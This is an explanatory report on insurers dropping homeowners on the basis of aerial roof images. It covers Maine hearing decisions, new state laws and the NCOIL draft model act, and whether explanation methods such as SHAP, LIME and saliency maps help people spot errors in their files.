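In Fairfield, the Colemans had to persuade Liberty Mutual that their roof was sound. At a hearing in Maine, the insurer would bear the burden of proving that the roof was failing, so it should lose if nobody could tell from the picture whether a dark patch was moss or a solar panel.

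The insurer also has to prove more than the condition of the house. The law allows non-renewal for reasons on a statutory list of grounds for cancellation, such as an owner's failure to follow "reasonable loss control recommendations" (requests to reduce a risk) within 90 days of notice. Any other reason must be a good-faith one related to the insurability of the property. Under the statute, an insurer's statement that a house falls outside its underwriting guidelines is not sufficient proof on its own. An insurer that drops every house below a certain roof rating would therefore have to explain what the rating had to do with the risk, as well as show that the house scored below the cutoff.

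Maine law used to require an insurer's reason to be "rationally related" to insurability. In a 2004 case about a home daycare business, the state's highest court read that phrase to mean that an insurer needed only "a reasonably conceivable state of facts" to support its decision. As the court recounted in *Peerless Insurance Company v. Maine Bureau of Insurance*, legislators worried that insurers would benefit from this lower standard, and they removed the word "rationally".

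The Maine Bureau of Insurance has since also applied the law to insurers that dropped customers only because they no longer worked with the customers' insurance agents. In *Termination of Agency Relationships and Maine’s Cancellation Control Acts*, it told some insurers that this was unlawful, because policyholders have a right to renew unless the insurer can demonstrate one of the reasons in the statutes. By the same reasoning, an insurer that merely wanted fewer customers would presumably need one of those reasons to drop a particular house.

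The right to a hearing generally doesn't cover a homeowner whose policy is less than 90 days old when the cancellation notice arrives. It covers only owner-occupied homes with no more than four units, which is why the owner lost in *Amy Ampuja v. Interinsurance Exchange of the Automobile Club* (2025). If an owner replaces the policy before the process is over, the bureau dismisses the case without deciding who was right, and she loses the chance to clear her record with the old insurer.

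### What Maine homeowners complained of

On March 19, 2025, the bureau issued a bulletin to insurers, *Use of Aerial Imagery by Homeowners Insurers*, in response to two years of inquiries and hearing requests about non-renewals based mainly or entirely on aerial images. In some cases, the insurer had not told the homeowner that it was relying on an image, and the homeowner found out only shortly before the hearing.

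Homeowners reported images that showed the wrong building, did not clearly show any damage, or were out of date, in some cases by more than 18 months. They also complained that the notices were too vague to act on, that insurers did not provide copies of the images, and that they could not dispute the findings with the company unless they asked for a hearing or complained to the bureau. The bulletin gives no figures for any of these complaints.

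The bureau advised treating an aerial image as one tool among several and, if the image is inconclusive, getting recent and clear information, for example from a physical inspection. Blurry, older pictures that seem to show stained shingles usually won't be enough on their own to prove that a roof must be replaced. That would have helped Davis, whose insurer had a grainy picture more than a year old. Streaks in a recent, sharp image would leave more room for argument, and the insurer would then have to connect them to the risk.

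In Maine, a homeowner who requests a hearing may see the evidence the insurer relied on, including the photograph, but by then the insurer has already sent its notice. The bulletin recommends as best practice that insurers warn the owner before starting a non-renewal, send her the images, and let her dispute them or supply newer information. The bureau added that many requests are resolved before the hearing once homeowners can give insurers more accurate information.

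### How the Maine hearings ended

The Maine Bureau of Insurance posts short summaries of its decisions. Between early 2023 and April 2026, it decided at least 15 cases in which an insurer tried to cancel or not renew a homeowner's policy because of the property's condition or because the property didn't meet the insurer's guidelines. Owners won 12 and insurers won three.

In three of the 12 cases, the insurer could not prove the facts it relied on. In *Justin Stimpson v. American Modern Property and Casualty Insurance Company* (2024), the company complained that the owner had not documented his roof repairs, but it couldn't show that the roof problem existed when it sent the notice. In *Fred Guterl and Jude Webster-Guterl v. Amica Mutual Insurance Company* (2024), Amica could not prove that the owners had failed to fix the condition properly and on time. In *Gladys Berube v. Allstate Insurance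 Company* (2026), Allstate told the owner that her property had changed substantially since the last renewal but could not prove it.

Five insurers lost because they could not show that their demand or guideline was reasonable or related to insurability. In *Teddy Newell and Pamela Barker v. Union Mutual Fire Insurance Company* (2024), a longstanding condition did not meet the company's guidelines, but the company failed to show that the concerns behind those guidelines were related to insurability. Insurers failed in similar ways in *Steven Woodard v. Travelers Personal Insurance Company* (2025) and *Robert Mancini v. Travelers Home and Marine Insurance Company* (2024). In *Raymond F. Wiers v. United Services Automobile Association* (2024), the company could not prove that any of the recommendations it had properly sent were reasonable. In *Cowenhoven Camp LLC v. Underwriters at Lloyd's,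 London* (2024), the owner had done what the company recommended, and the company could not justify its separate guideline on replacement cost. These cases matter most for someone in Davis's position, because an owner can win on these grounds even if the insurer is right about what is on the roof.

The other four owners won because of faults in the notice, the communication or the policy. In *Lisa Mahan v. Travelers Indemnity Company of America* (2024), the reason the insurer gave was not specific and credible. In *Mark and Stephanie McLean v. American Modern Property and Casualty Insurance Company* (2026), the insurer could not prove that it had sent the owners its recommendations.

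The remaining two decisions both concern Mary Bugg. In December 2025 she defeated a cancellation because the notice had reached her less than 20 days before the policy was due to end (*Mary Bugg v. Union Mutual Fire Insurance Company*, 2025). The insurer tried again to cancel within weeks, and she won again because her policy did not list the insurer's reason as a ground for cancellation (*Mary Bugg v. Union Mutual Fire Insurance Company*, 2026). Neither ruling settled whether the insurer's concerns about her property were sound.

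Insurers won when they could document that they had made reasonable requests. In *Lance Mattatall v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company* (2025) and *Christine Lallier v. Patrons Oxford Insurance Company* (2024), they proved that they had sent their recommendations, that several of these were reasonable, and that the owner had not complied within 90 days. The owner in *Tamika Dias v. The Travelers Home and Marine Insurance Company* (2023) had not confirmed the repair of a hazard that the company learned of during an earlier claim. The procedure therefore still allows an insurer to drop a house in bad condition, but under the recommendations ground the insurer must give the owner about twice as long as Schueler had.

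The totals shift with the choice of cases. Four more decisions mix the property's condition with something else. Insurers won three of these:

- *Adrienne Caldwell v. Casco Indemnity Company* (2024), over repeated water damage and an owner who did not cooperate with inspections
- *Samuel Buksbaum and Claire Shernoff v. Concord General Mutual Insurance Company* (2024), over missing alarms
- *Daniel Fiveland v. Patrons Oxford Insurance Company* (2024), over a false or misleading statement about the property

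The owners won the fourth, *Nathan and Laura Calderwood v. Concord General Mutual Insurance Company* (2023), which involved a fire as well as other hazards. With these included, owners won 13 and insurers six. Insurers also won three decisions from 2020 and 2021: *Tammy and George Rugh v. Patrons Oxford Insurance Company* (2020), about a neglected roof, *Garland Hurd v. Patriot Insurance Co* (2020), and *Stephan Gagnon v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (2021). Adding them brings the totals to 13 for owners and nine for insurers. None of these totals includes all of the bureau's decisions.

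The decisions are also a poor guide to an ordinary owner's chances, because insurers and owners settle many cases before the hearing and owners who find other insurance drop out. More importantly, none of the summaries mentions aerial imagery, though several refer to inspections without describing them. The decisions therefore show how the procedure works and what insurers have to prove, but not how often the images are wrong.

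### What nobody has counted

The closest thing to a count of unfounded non-renewals comes from 7 On Your Side, whose reporters reviewed more than a thousand cases. They concluded that most people had lost coverage over problems that did not exist or that the owners had disproved, ABC7 News reported. The station did not explain how it chose the cases or decided that an owner had disproved the insurer's reason. People who write to a consumer reporter are also more likely than others to think their insurer made a mistake. The review covered every kind of reason for non-renewal, including supposedly missed automatic payments, so it does not give an error rate for aerial images.

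No regulator, insurer or researcher appears to have published how many homeowners lose coverage because of an aerial image, or what share of them see the image, dispute it and win. News reports can't supply these figures, because an owner whose insurer corrects a mistake after one phone call has little reason to contact a television station, and an owner who buys another policy without checking may never learn that there was a mistake.

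The number of successful appeals would not be enough to show how often the notices were wrong. Suppose an insurer sends 1,000 notices, 50 owners appeal, and 40 of them win. The insurer could call that an error rate of 4 percent, and a consumer group could call it 80 percent. To find out which is closer, someone would have to inspect a random sample of the houses whose owners did not appeal.

Maine's bureau could answer part of the question from its own files. It provides the full text of its decisions on request, and those texts may identify which inspections were aerial. Its records of hearing requests could show how many cases ended when an insurer looked at newer evidence.

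## What must insurers now show homeowners, and what can homeowners challenge?

In Maine, a homeowner can take her insurer before a state official. Newer rules on aerial images mostly leave the insurer to judge the dispute, but they try to give the owner a better chance of persuading it. They let her see the image, limit how old it can be, and give her time to fix what it shows. Georgia, Indiana and Louisiana have passed laws of this kind.

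More states have issued bulletins, which are letters from an insurance department to the companies it regulates. Amy Bach, executive director of United Policyholders, told a committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) that she had counted 14 by June 2026 (minutes in NCOIL, *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting*, 2026). NCOIL is a group of state lawmakers that drafts model laws for states to copy.

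### What regulators have asked for

A bulletin usually explains how the department interprets the law it already enforces, or what it considers good practice. A homeowner can quote the bulletin in a complaint, and an insurer that ignores it risks trouble with its regulator. But a bulletin doesn't generally give her a new right she can enforce herself.

After complaints from homeowners, Tennessee's insurance department told companies in April 2026 that aerial images should not be the only information they use in a decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Another State, Tennessee, Warns Insurers About the Proper Use of Drone Images* (2026). Images that do not accurately reflect a roof's condition are not enough on their own to show that the owner must replace it. A second Tennessee bulletin requires insurers to keep the images in their files, according to a summary by NAMIC, the National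 Association of Mutual Insurance Companies. The department could then check later what the underwriter saw.

Vermont was circulating a stricter draft among insurers. It would require a physical inspection whenever an image is out of focus, blurry, old or low-resolution, and would set a maximum image age of 15 months. It would also apply to pricing and claims.

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) found that regulators generally accept aerial imagery as a legitimate tool. Regulators expect insurers to check the quality and date of the images and to include their standards in the rules they file with the state. When an owner raises a challenge, regulators expect the insurer to follow up with an inspection "where appropriate", which leaves the insurer much discretion over whether to inspect.

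The Massachusetts Division of Insurance tells homeowners that there is no formal appeal. State Representative David LeBoeuf told the NCOIL committee that some insurers in the state send the photographs immediately with a non-renewal and others do not.

### Three statutes

Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1344* (2026) is the most detailed of the three laws and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Indiana General Assembly's law has been in force since July 1, 2026. Louisiana's is a single short rule, published in FindLaw's *Louisiana Revised Statutes Tit. 22, § 1339* (2023). The table also includes NCOIL's draft *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026), which is not law anywhere but could become the template for other states.

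| | When the rule applies | Image | Maximum age | Time to cure | Appeal | Inspection if the owner disputes the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Image is "a basis" for cancellation or non-renewal | Copy, or instructions for getting one, in the notice | 12 months | At least 60 days | To the insurer | Not required |
| Indiana | Image is the "sole reason" for non-renewal | On request | 24 months | At least 60 days | To the insurer | Not required |
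| Louisiana | Insurer relies solely on images to identify the condition | No duty in this section | 24 months | None in this section | None in this section | Not required |
| NCOIL draft, May 2026 | Image is the "sole reason" for non-renewal | On request | 24 months | The state's notice period | To the insurer | Not required |

None of these texts requires an insurer to visit a house when the owner says the image is wrong. Georgia and Indiana allow insurers to inspect repairs before accepting them, but do not require it.

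### When is a picture the "sole reason"?

The wording in the second column determines how many homeowners benefit from the provisions in the other columns. At the NCOIL meeting in June 2026, Wes Bissett of the Independent Insurance Agents and Brokers of America, which represents agents who sell the policies, objected to the phrase "sole reason" in the model act. He argued that insurers weigh a variety of factors, so no insurer ever bases a decision entirely on an aerial image, and the protections would never apply. He called the phrase a "poison pill" and said he would almost prefer no model act to one that contained it. Bach agreed that the model wouldn't be worth passing with that loophole.

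Bissett suggested that the rules apply instead either when an insurer bases a non-renewal "in whole or in part" on an image, or when the non-renewal would not have happened without the image. Larry Walker, an insurance agent for 30 years and the Georgia senator who carried HB 1344, pointed out that his state's law requires only that the image be "a basis".

Suppose an insurer's guideline is not to renew the policy on any home whose roof is both stained and more than 15 years old, and an aerial image shows stains on a 19-year-old roof. In Indiana, the insurer can answer that the roof's age was also a reason, so the owner has no right under this law to see the image or to fix the roof. In Georgia, she has both rights because the image was a basis for the decision. The but-for test would protect her too, because the insurer would have renewed the policy if it had not seen the stains.

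Georgia's wording and the but-for test lead to different results only if the insurer had enough reasons without the image. For example, an insurer might cite an owner's stained roof when it would have dropped her anyway for three recent claims. The but-for test would not protect her. Georgia's law would still apply and, read literally, would require the insurer to renew once she had fixed the roof, whatever her claims history. Insurers will probably contest that reading. Indiana's law avoids this problem because it lets an insurer refuse to cover a repaired house for a reason unrelated to the defect.

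Another weakness of "sole reason" is that an image is, strictly speaking, evidence and not a reason. The insurer declines to renew because the roof looks worn, and the image is how it found out. Louisiana's rule is drafted more carefully and applies when the insurer relied solely on images "to identify the specific condition" behind its decision. In the invented case, the insurer learned of the stains only from the picture, so Louisiana's rule would apply even though the roof's age also counted. But that rule only restricts how old the image can be, and an insurer with an older image could avoid the restriction by adding other evidence of the stains, such as a photograph from the street.

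The phrase also fits badly with regulators' advice. Tennessee's bulletin tells insurers not to rely on images alone. If Tennessee also adopted a law like Indiana's, an insurer that followed the bulletin would owe the homeowner nothing under that law, because the image would not be the sole reason.

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1261* (2026), as introduced, had broader wording than the enacted law and covered images that an insurer used to aid its decision. The narrower wording matters beyond Indiana because Representative Matt Lehman, who sponsored the state's law, used it as the basis for NCOIL's current model act.

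### The model act

The NCOIL committee had already narrowly voted down an earlier version, the *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2025), after discussing it for more than a year. LeBoeuf and Representative Brian Lampton of Ohio sponsored that version. According to Bissett, the main dispute was whether insurers would have to send the image to every affected homeowner or only to those who asked. Lampton said he had feared unintended consequences and was happier with Lehman's version.

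The committee discussed the new draft again in Boston in July 2026, but NCOIL did not adopt it among the model acts it approved there, according to its newsletter (NCOIL 2026). Lehman had said that if Boston was too early, he would aim for the fall meeting, which NCOIL scheduled for November 19 to 22 in Florida.

In June he acknowledged concerns about "sole reason" and about the age and quality of the photographs, and said he liked what Georgia had done. Walker warned that states would pass their own laws anyway, and that NCOIL would miss its chance to make them uniform.

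### Who falls outside Georgia's law

Georgia's law defines aerial images as photographs from an aircraft, drone, balloon or unmanned aerial system, but the sentence that creates the insurer's duties covers images "produced by an unmanned aerial system or satellite". An insurer that uses photographs from planes with a pilot on board could therefore argue that they trigger none of the duties.

A homeowner could reply that legislators had no reason to include aircraft and balloons in the definition if they meant to leave them out of the rule. That is the more sensible reading, and a court would probably prefer it, since the narrow one would exempt much of the photography that led to the law. Still, the first owner to challenge a picture from a crewed plane under the law may have to argue the point. An earlier bill, Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 409* (2026), used the same words, so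 the flaw seems to have carried over. The insurance commissioner has to write rules to enforce the law and could perhaps clear this up, but the proposals in Georgia Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Hearing on New Rules and Regulations Scheduled for July 29, 2026* (2026) included no rule on aerial images.

The law also protects only homes that the title holder uses as a primary residence. In Georgia, the Hoovers' second house would have had no protection. Surplus lines insurers, which sell policies without a regular state license and often insure houses that other companies refuse, have no duties under the law. The law does apply to the state's FAIR Plan, the insurer of last resort.

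The law covers cancellation and non-renewal. The version of SB 409 that the Georgia Senate passed also covered refusals to accept new customers, reductions in coverage and increases in premiums, and it limited images to nine months, but the enacted law includes none of these provisions. An insurer that raises a homeowner's premium because of a stained roof does not have to show her the image or give her a chance to fix the roof, even though the increase could exceed the cost of cleaning it.

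Georgia Senate's *President Pro Tempore Larry Walker III Highlights Consumer Protections* (2026), a press release on the signing of the law, gave its start date as July 1, 2026. The enacted text gives January 1, 2027, and applies to policies that insurers issue or renew on or after that day. A homeowner who last renewed in the fall of 2026 and receives a non-renewal notice in the summer of 2027 may therefore not have the new rights.

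### Getting the picture in time

Rules that make the owner ask for the image use up some of the time she has to respond. Emily Rogan of United Policyholders made this objection to NCOIL's earlier draft in *UP comments on NCOIL Aerial Imagery Model Act* (2025), pointing out that the owner is probably trying to appeal, repair the roof and shop for another policy all at once. LeBoeuf gave the committee an example from the states that require only 30 days' notice of non-renewal. A homeowner might call within five days of the notice and not receive the photographs until day 25, leaving her five days to find out that the picture shows the wrong house, or to hire a roofer if it shows the right one.

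Bach answered that an insurer with a digital image should attach it to the notice. Walker, whose state allows insurers to send instructions for viewing the image online, did not think that was too big a burden. Bissett's group also wanted owners to have the images, but would accept making owners request them if that was necessary to pass a model act.

Indiana softens the problem by giving the owner at least 60 days to cure the defect. That period starts when the insurer "identifies the specific conditions" under the law's notice provision, but the provision requires the notice only to include information on how to request the images. If the notice is no more specific than "roof condition", the insurer could argue that the 60 days have begun, and the owner could argue that they begin when she sees the picture. NCOIL's draft model act is weaker because it ties the cure period to each state's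 notice period. A drafting note encourages states to extend that period to at least 60 days, but a state could adopt the act without doing so.

Georgia requires insurers to explain in the notice how to reverse the decision, including the specific standards that repairs must meet. This would have helped Gartenmann when her insurer told her to trim her trees. It would have helped the Colemans less, because the law does not require the insurer to mark the defect on the image. SB 409 came closer to that by requiring images "that show the specific condition or conditions" at issue.

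Georgia gives the owner her 60 days even if they run past the end of the notice period. But the new section doesn't require insurers to keep the old policy in force during that time, whereas Maine's insurers must do so while a hearing is pending. So an owner whose roofer finishes on day 58 might have the right to a renewal but still have a gap in coverage. Hurricanes and other severe weather have made policies hard to replace in Georgia, and Walker said an owner with a gap may end up paying for whatever insurance her mortgage company can arrange, which mainly protects the mortgage company.

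### How old can an image be?

Several owners whose disputes made the news would have had a much easier time under Georgia's 12-month limit on image age than under the 24-month limit in Indiana and Louisiana. In Georgia, Nationwide would have needed a newer image to drop Davis. An Indiana insurer could still use an image more than 18 months old, like some of those Maine homeowners complained about.

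Insurers would rather have no fixed limit on the age of images. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA, 2026) asked NCOIL to require only that images be "reasonably current and reliable for the underwriting decision", and said 24 months was appropriate if the model act had to contain a number. A flexible standard can suit a regulator who is willing to enforce it case by case. It is much less useful to a homeowner, who can check the date on a photograph but can't easily prove that a 20-month-old image isn't reasonably current.

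Nearmap, which sells aerial images to insurers, wanted a tighter rule than any of the three states adopted. In its *Comments on the NCOIL Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026), the company proposed that images be no more than nine months old, so that they would come from the policy period under review. It argued that survey flights already cover most towns and suburbs more than once a year. It also proposed that images used to support a non-renewal be no coarser than 7.5 centimeters per pixel, arguing that coarser images cannot reliably show the conditions that matter to underwriters.

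The company has an obvious interest in such rules, since insurers that use cheaper or older images would have to buy better ones. It illustrated its proposal with one of its sharper images, at 4.3 centimeters, beside one at 15 centimeters, the coarser of the two resolutions that Vexcel and Verisk sell. But its technical point is consistent with the relative sizes of shingles and pixels, and a leading supplier thinks a common grade of image is not good enough for dropping a customer.

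Senator Lana Theis of Michigan, who chairs the NCOIL committee, opposed a short age limit on images because planes rarely photograph the thinly populated north of her state. Walker replied that Michigan could choose 18 months or two years. Even under a short limit, an insurer without a recent picture could still send someone to inspect the roof, and could drop the house if the roof was bad. Inspections would cost more in remote areas, but homeowners there may also have the fewest other insurers to choose from.

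No limit on image age removes the problem entirely, because an image of an acceptable age may still predate a repair, as David Tobias, Nearmap's chief product officer, warned insurers (Rabb, 2026, *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1 With Changes on Images*). If owners replace their roofs every 20 years on average, about 5 percent of houses get a new roof in any 12 months and 10 percent in any 24. The share would be higher among roofs that software has graded as worn, since owners are most likely to replace those. Images close to the Georgia limit would therefore be wrong about at least one flagged house in 20, even if the software read every one perfectly. An insurer could catch most of these cases by asking the owner about recent work before it sends the notice.

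### Proving that the roof is fixed

Georgia and Indiana both require the insurer to offer a renewal to an owner who proves that she has fixed the problem. This is probably the most valuable right in either law. The California homeowners who had their roofs washed to satisfy an insurer had no guarantee of renewal. Walker told the committee that he expects insurers not to "move the goalposts" by asking for a new roof and then finding another reason to drop the customer after she has paid for it.

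APCIA wanted to change the duty in the model act from offering a renewal to considering one, because people can disagree over whether a repair is good enough. Paul Martin of NAMIC similarly worried that an owner might put on a new roof badly and then demand renewal. The concern is fair, but the draft already addresses most of it by letting the insurer assess the work against the standards it gave the owner at the start. If the insurer only had to consider renewing, an owner could spend thousands of dollars, pass that inspection and still lose her policy. Theis also objected to any rule requiring professional repairs, since many owners do the work at least as well themselves.

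APCIA also argued that the model act would hold insurers to stricter standards when they use aerial images than when they use other tools. This is true, and a careless inspector's report can harm an owner as much as a bad photograph. But it is a better argument for giving the same rights to owners whom an inspector has misjudged than for removing those rights from the act.

Georgia also requires that any images the owner submits be "of equal or greater resolution and quality" than the insurer's, except in circumstances that the commissioner's rules will describe. If resolution means the width of roof that one pixel covers, almost any phone can meet the resolution requirement. From 20 meters away, each pixel in a typical phone photo covers about 7 millimeters of roof, roughly a tenth of the width covered by a pixel in a 7.5-centimeter aerial image. "Quality" is harder to define. An insurer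 could use this wording to reject a blurred or badly lit picture, much as Kathman's insurer, by her account, used the format of her photographs.

The standard is most likely to hurt an owner who wants to show when something changed. She might have an old real estate listing photo or a free satellite image showing her new roof already in place, and either could be less detailed than the insurer's picture. The standard appears in the paragraph about documenting repairs, not the one about appeals, so an owner who says the insurer photographed the wrong house can argue that it doesn't apply to her. It doesn't apply to invoices or a roofer's written report.

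### What an appeal can cover

The appeals in Georgia and Indiana are meant to correct "any errors or misunderstandings". A wrong address, an outdated picture or a shadow that looks like a hole fits that description. But the insurer runs the process, and neither law sets a deadline for its answer, requires a different employee to review the case, or provides for an outside decision-maker. Neither law would clearly have forbidden Liberty Mutual from leaving the Hoovers' appeal unanswered.

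Homeowners who accept what the image shows but think it should not matter are in a weaker position. In Georgia, Davis would have received a recent image, a description of the repairs Nationwide wanted and 60 days to make them. She would have had no clear way to argue that the streaks on her roof were harmless, because the aerial-image rules do not require the insurer to link the condition to the risk of a claim. Maine's hearing officers can consider whether the two are linked.

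Bills in California and New York would go further than the enacted laws. According to NAMIC's summary, they would limit images to 180 days, give owners copies and a right to dispute them, and require insurers to tell policyholders every year that they may collect aerial images. Bach told the NCOIL committee in June 2026 that the California bill seemed close to passing. Under the Georgia, Indiana and Louisiana laws, a homeowner can still learn about the photography only when she is about to lose her policy. A yearly notice would tell her earlier, and could prompt her to report a new roof before anyone grades the old one.

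A 2026 bill in the Hawaii State Legislature would have added limits on how insurers share data from aerial images with one another, which could have kept an error about a home from reaching the owner's next insurer.

### Scores with no picture to check

Martin gave the committee an example of a problem that a photograph of the roof wouldn't resolve. An insurer may worry about wildfire because of unmanaged vegetation beyond the property line, which the owner can't clear because the land isn't hers. Wildfire scores, which estimate the risk to a house from its surroundings as well as its construction, regularly include factors of this kind.

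California adopted section 2644.9 of its insurance regulations in 2022. It requires an insurer that uses a wildfire score to set prices to tell the owner her score and where it falls in the range of possible scores. The insurer must also explain in plain language which features of the property affected the score and what she could do to lower it. She can appeal to the insurer, which has 10 calendar days to acknowledge the appeal and 30 to decide it. Those deadlines are an advantage over the Georgia and Indiana laws on images.

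The list of features can help a homeowner find errors, much as a photograph does in a roof dispute. If the insurer's file describes a wood-shingle roof and the house has a metal one, the owner can see the error and prove it. But she can't change other parts of the score. In a simplified example, a house scores 80 out of 100, with 60 points from the slope and the surrounding forest and 20 from the house and yard. If the insurer won't cover houses that score above 50, the owner could win every argument about her own property, bring the score down to 60, and still not qualify for a policy with that company. The appeal could lower her premium, but the regulation would not require the insurer to keep her as a customer.

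Colorado followed in 2025 with House Bill 25-1182, which covers insurers that use wildfire or catastrophe models to assess homes. It likewise gives homeowners information about their scores and a way to appeal them.

Rules of this kind bind insurers, so they don't help owners challenge a score that another company publishes. First Street, for example, publishes climate risk scores for individual properties, and Florida sued the company in October 2026. An owner who thinks a published score is putting off buyers has no policy notice to respond to and no insurer to appeal to.

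Regulators are also trying to examine the companies that produce the scores. NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*, released for comment in July 2026, proposes a process to help states ensure that insurers comply with the law when they use outside data and models. The first phase covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes home insurance.

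A regulator who compared thousands of scores might find that a model overestimates the risk to every house with a certain type of roof. But a homeowner whose file lists the wrong roof type would still have to find that mistake herself.

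## Does an explanation help a person find the mistake?

A homeowner whose file lists the wrong type of roof can receive an explanation of her score and still not learn of the error. Most explanation methods describe how a model used the facts in the file, and that description can be accurate even if the facts are wrong. An explanation helps her find the error only if it names the wrong fact in enough detail for her to recognize it.

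### Three ways to explain a score

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. Suppose an insurer's model scores houses from 0 to 100, with an average of 70, and gives one house 52. An attribution might assign −14 points to the condition of the roof, −6 to the age of the house and +2 to a nearby fire station, which together account for the 18-point gap.

SHAP, a common attribution method, compares the house with a reference group of other houses. It starts from the group's average score, swaps in the facts about this house one at a time, and records how much each swap moves the score. Because the order of the swaps can matter, it averages over all possible orders. If the model simply adds up points, with 4 points per step on the roof rating, a rating of 3 against a group average of 6.5 contributes 4 × (3 − 6.5) = −14 points.

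LIME, another common method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the house's data and fits a simple linear formula to the results. For this house, it would give the roof rating a weight of about 4, meaning that raising the rating by one step would add about 4 points.

Reason codes are short standard phrases such as "length of credit history". Lenders in the US, who by law must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, often choose them from a scorecard that awards points for each factor. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two methods that the official commentary on the rules offers as examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented case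 with a passing score of 60:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 24 | 23 |
| Income | 20 | 21 | 24 |

The rules allow either of two comparisons for identifying the applicant's largest shortfall. Compared with applicants who barely passed, her largest shortfall is 9 points, for the share of her credit limit in use. Compared with all applicants, it is 12 points, for the length of her credit history.

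For images, the usual explanation is a highlighted region, also called a saliency map. The simplest version calculates how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colors the pixels with the largest effect. The outline that some roof software draws around damage marks what the software detected, while a saliency map estimates which pixels led to that detection.

### Why an accurate explanation can miss a wrong record

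In the notation introduced earlier, *x* stands for the true facts about a person, *x′* for the facts on file, and *m* for the model. An explanation of the score is calculated from *m* and *x′*, without using *x*. Two houses could have identical files, including a roof rating of 3, even though one roof is failing and the other is sound but was misread by the software. Both owners would learn that the condition of the roof lowered their score by 14 points, which would be correct in both cases because the rating did lower it by that much. A better explanation method would not help the owner of the sound roof, since even a perfect one would give both owners the same answer.

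*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out that an explanation can be correct but rest on inconsistent data. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, add that an explanation can draw only on the features the model has. If nobody recorded whether patients smoke, an explanation may attribute a disease to age when smoking caused it. If a scoring model receives only a roof rating, no explanation of that model can reveal that the dark patch on the roof is a solar panel.

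An insurer could also explain the earlier step, in which software reads the photograph, and a highlighted region is one way of doing so. Each kind of information exposes different mistakes:

| Mistake | "Roof condition lowered your score" | Close-up with the suspect patch highlighted | Whole photograph with its date and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows the neighbor's house | Hidden | Visible if she can recognize the roof | Visible |
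| The owner has replaced the roof since the flight | Hidden | Visible if she can recognize the old roof | Visible |
| The software took a solar panel for moss | Hidden | Visible if the highlight is accurate | Visible if she can guess which patch it was |
| The stain is real but harmless | Hidden | She sees the stain, but not why it matters | She sees the stain, but not why it matters |

The photograph reveals the most, but the Colemans in Fairfield had one and still could not tell what their insurer objected to in it. An owner in their position needs both the photograph and a mark on it showing what the software or underwriter found. The last row concerns the insurer's rule, which an owner could challenge only by learning how stains relate to claims.

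### When an explanation does reveal the error

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined policy submissions on contesting algorithmic decisions and found that they treated an explanation as a necessary step, because a person uses it to decide whether a challenge is worthwhile. This is reasonable, since a notice that gives the roof as the reason at least saves the owner from checking the trees, the wiring and the pool.

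An explanation can also expose an error directly. Huang and Grote return to Aisha, whose bank refused her a mortgage because of her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her the ratio it would have accepted, she can calculate her own, see that she already meets the limit, and conclude that something in the file must be wrong. She could also find the error if the bank told her the ratio it had on file. But if the notice lists only "debt-to-income ratio", she may assume that the bank's limit is stricter than she had thought. The explanation therefore has to give a value for a fact she can check herself.

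The explanation also has to include the wrong fact. Huang and Grote argue that nothing ensures this, because errors of this kind tend to be random. That is slightly too pessimistic, since an error large enough to change the outcome often ranks high among the reasons, but it may not in a close case. Suppose an applicant scores 57 when the passing score is 60, and her four largest shortfalls took 15, 12, 10 and 8 points off her score. Her file also wrongly lists a late payment, which took off another 5. Correcting it would raise her score to 62 and get her the loan, but a notice that listed only the top four reasons would leave it out.

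Huang and Grote propose instead that the bank show the applicant her record and have her confirm it, which would catch the late payment whatever its rank. They say this guarantees that someone will identify any error, but that is true only for facts she knows, and only if she reads the file carefully. Still, nobody has to guess in advance which entry is wrong.

An explanation can also raise suspicion by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a loan applicant who learns from LIME, an explanation method, that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, the opposite of what she would expect. They prove that even if her intuition is right, the conflict shows only that the model's estimates are wrong for someone with data similar to hers, not necessarily for her. Most models make such errors, so the lender could acknowledge the conflict and still refuse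 the loan.

Explanations have a better record of helping people find faults that affect many people. In an experiment in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), online workers tried to detect a fault in how a dataset handled missing values. Those who saw SHAP results, or plots from a transparent model that adds up a separate effect for each fact, did consistently better than those who saw LIME results or only the model's predictions. The plots combined 1,000 records at a time. An insurer or regulator could use such plots to notice, for instance, that software was giving the same poor grade to every roof hidden by trees, but a homeowner with only her own record would have nothing to compare it with.

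### How well explanations describe the model

When the error is in the model itself, it matters whether the explanation reflects what the model did. Some of the best-known tests of this are several years old, and later work has refined them without settling the problem.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's output. The researchers replaced what working classifiers had learned with random numbers, layer by layer. A randomized classifier can no longer recognize anything, so the highlights should change. They did with plain gradients and GradCAM, but barely changed with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, even after the researchers had randomized every layer. Those highlights looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without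 any training. On a roof, such highlights could trace a solar panel whether or not the panel had affected the grade.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends partly on the images. When each image contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image model and reports that the highlights change when the model's weights change. An insurer could demand such a test from its supplier, but a homeowner can't run one without access to the model.

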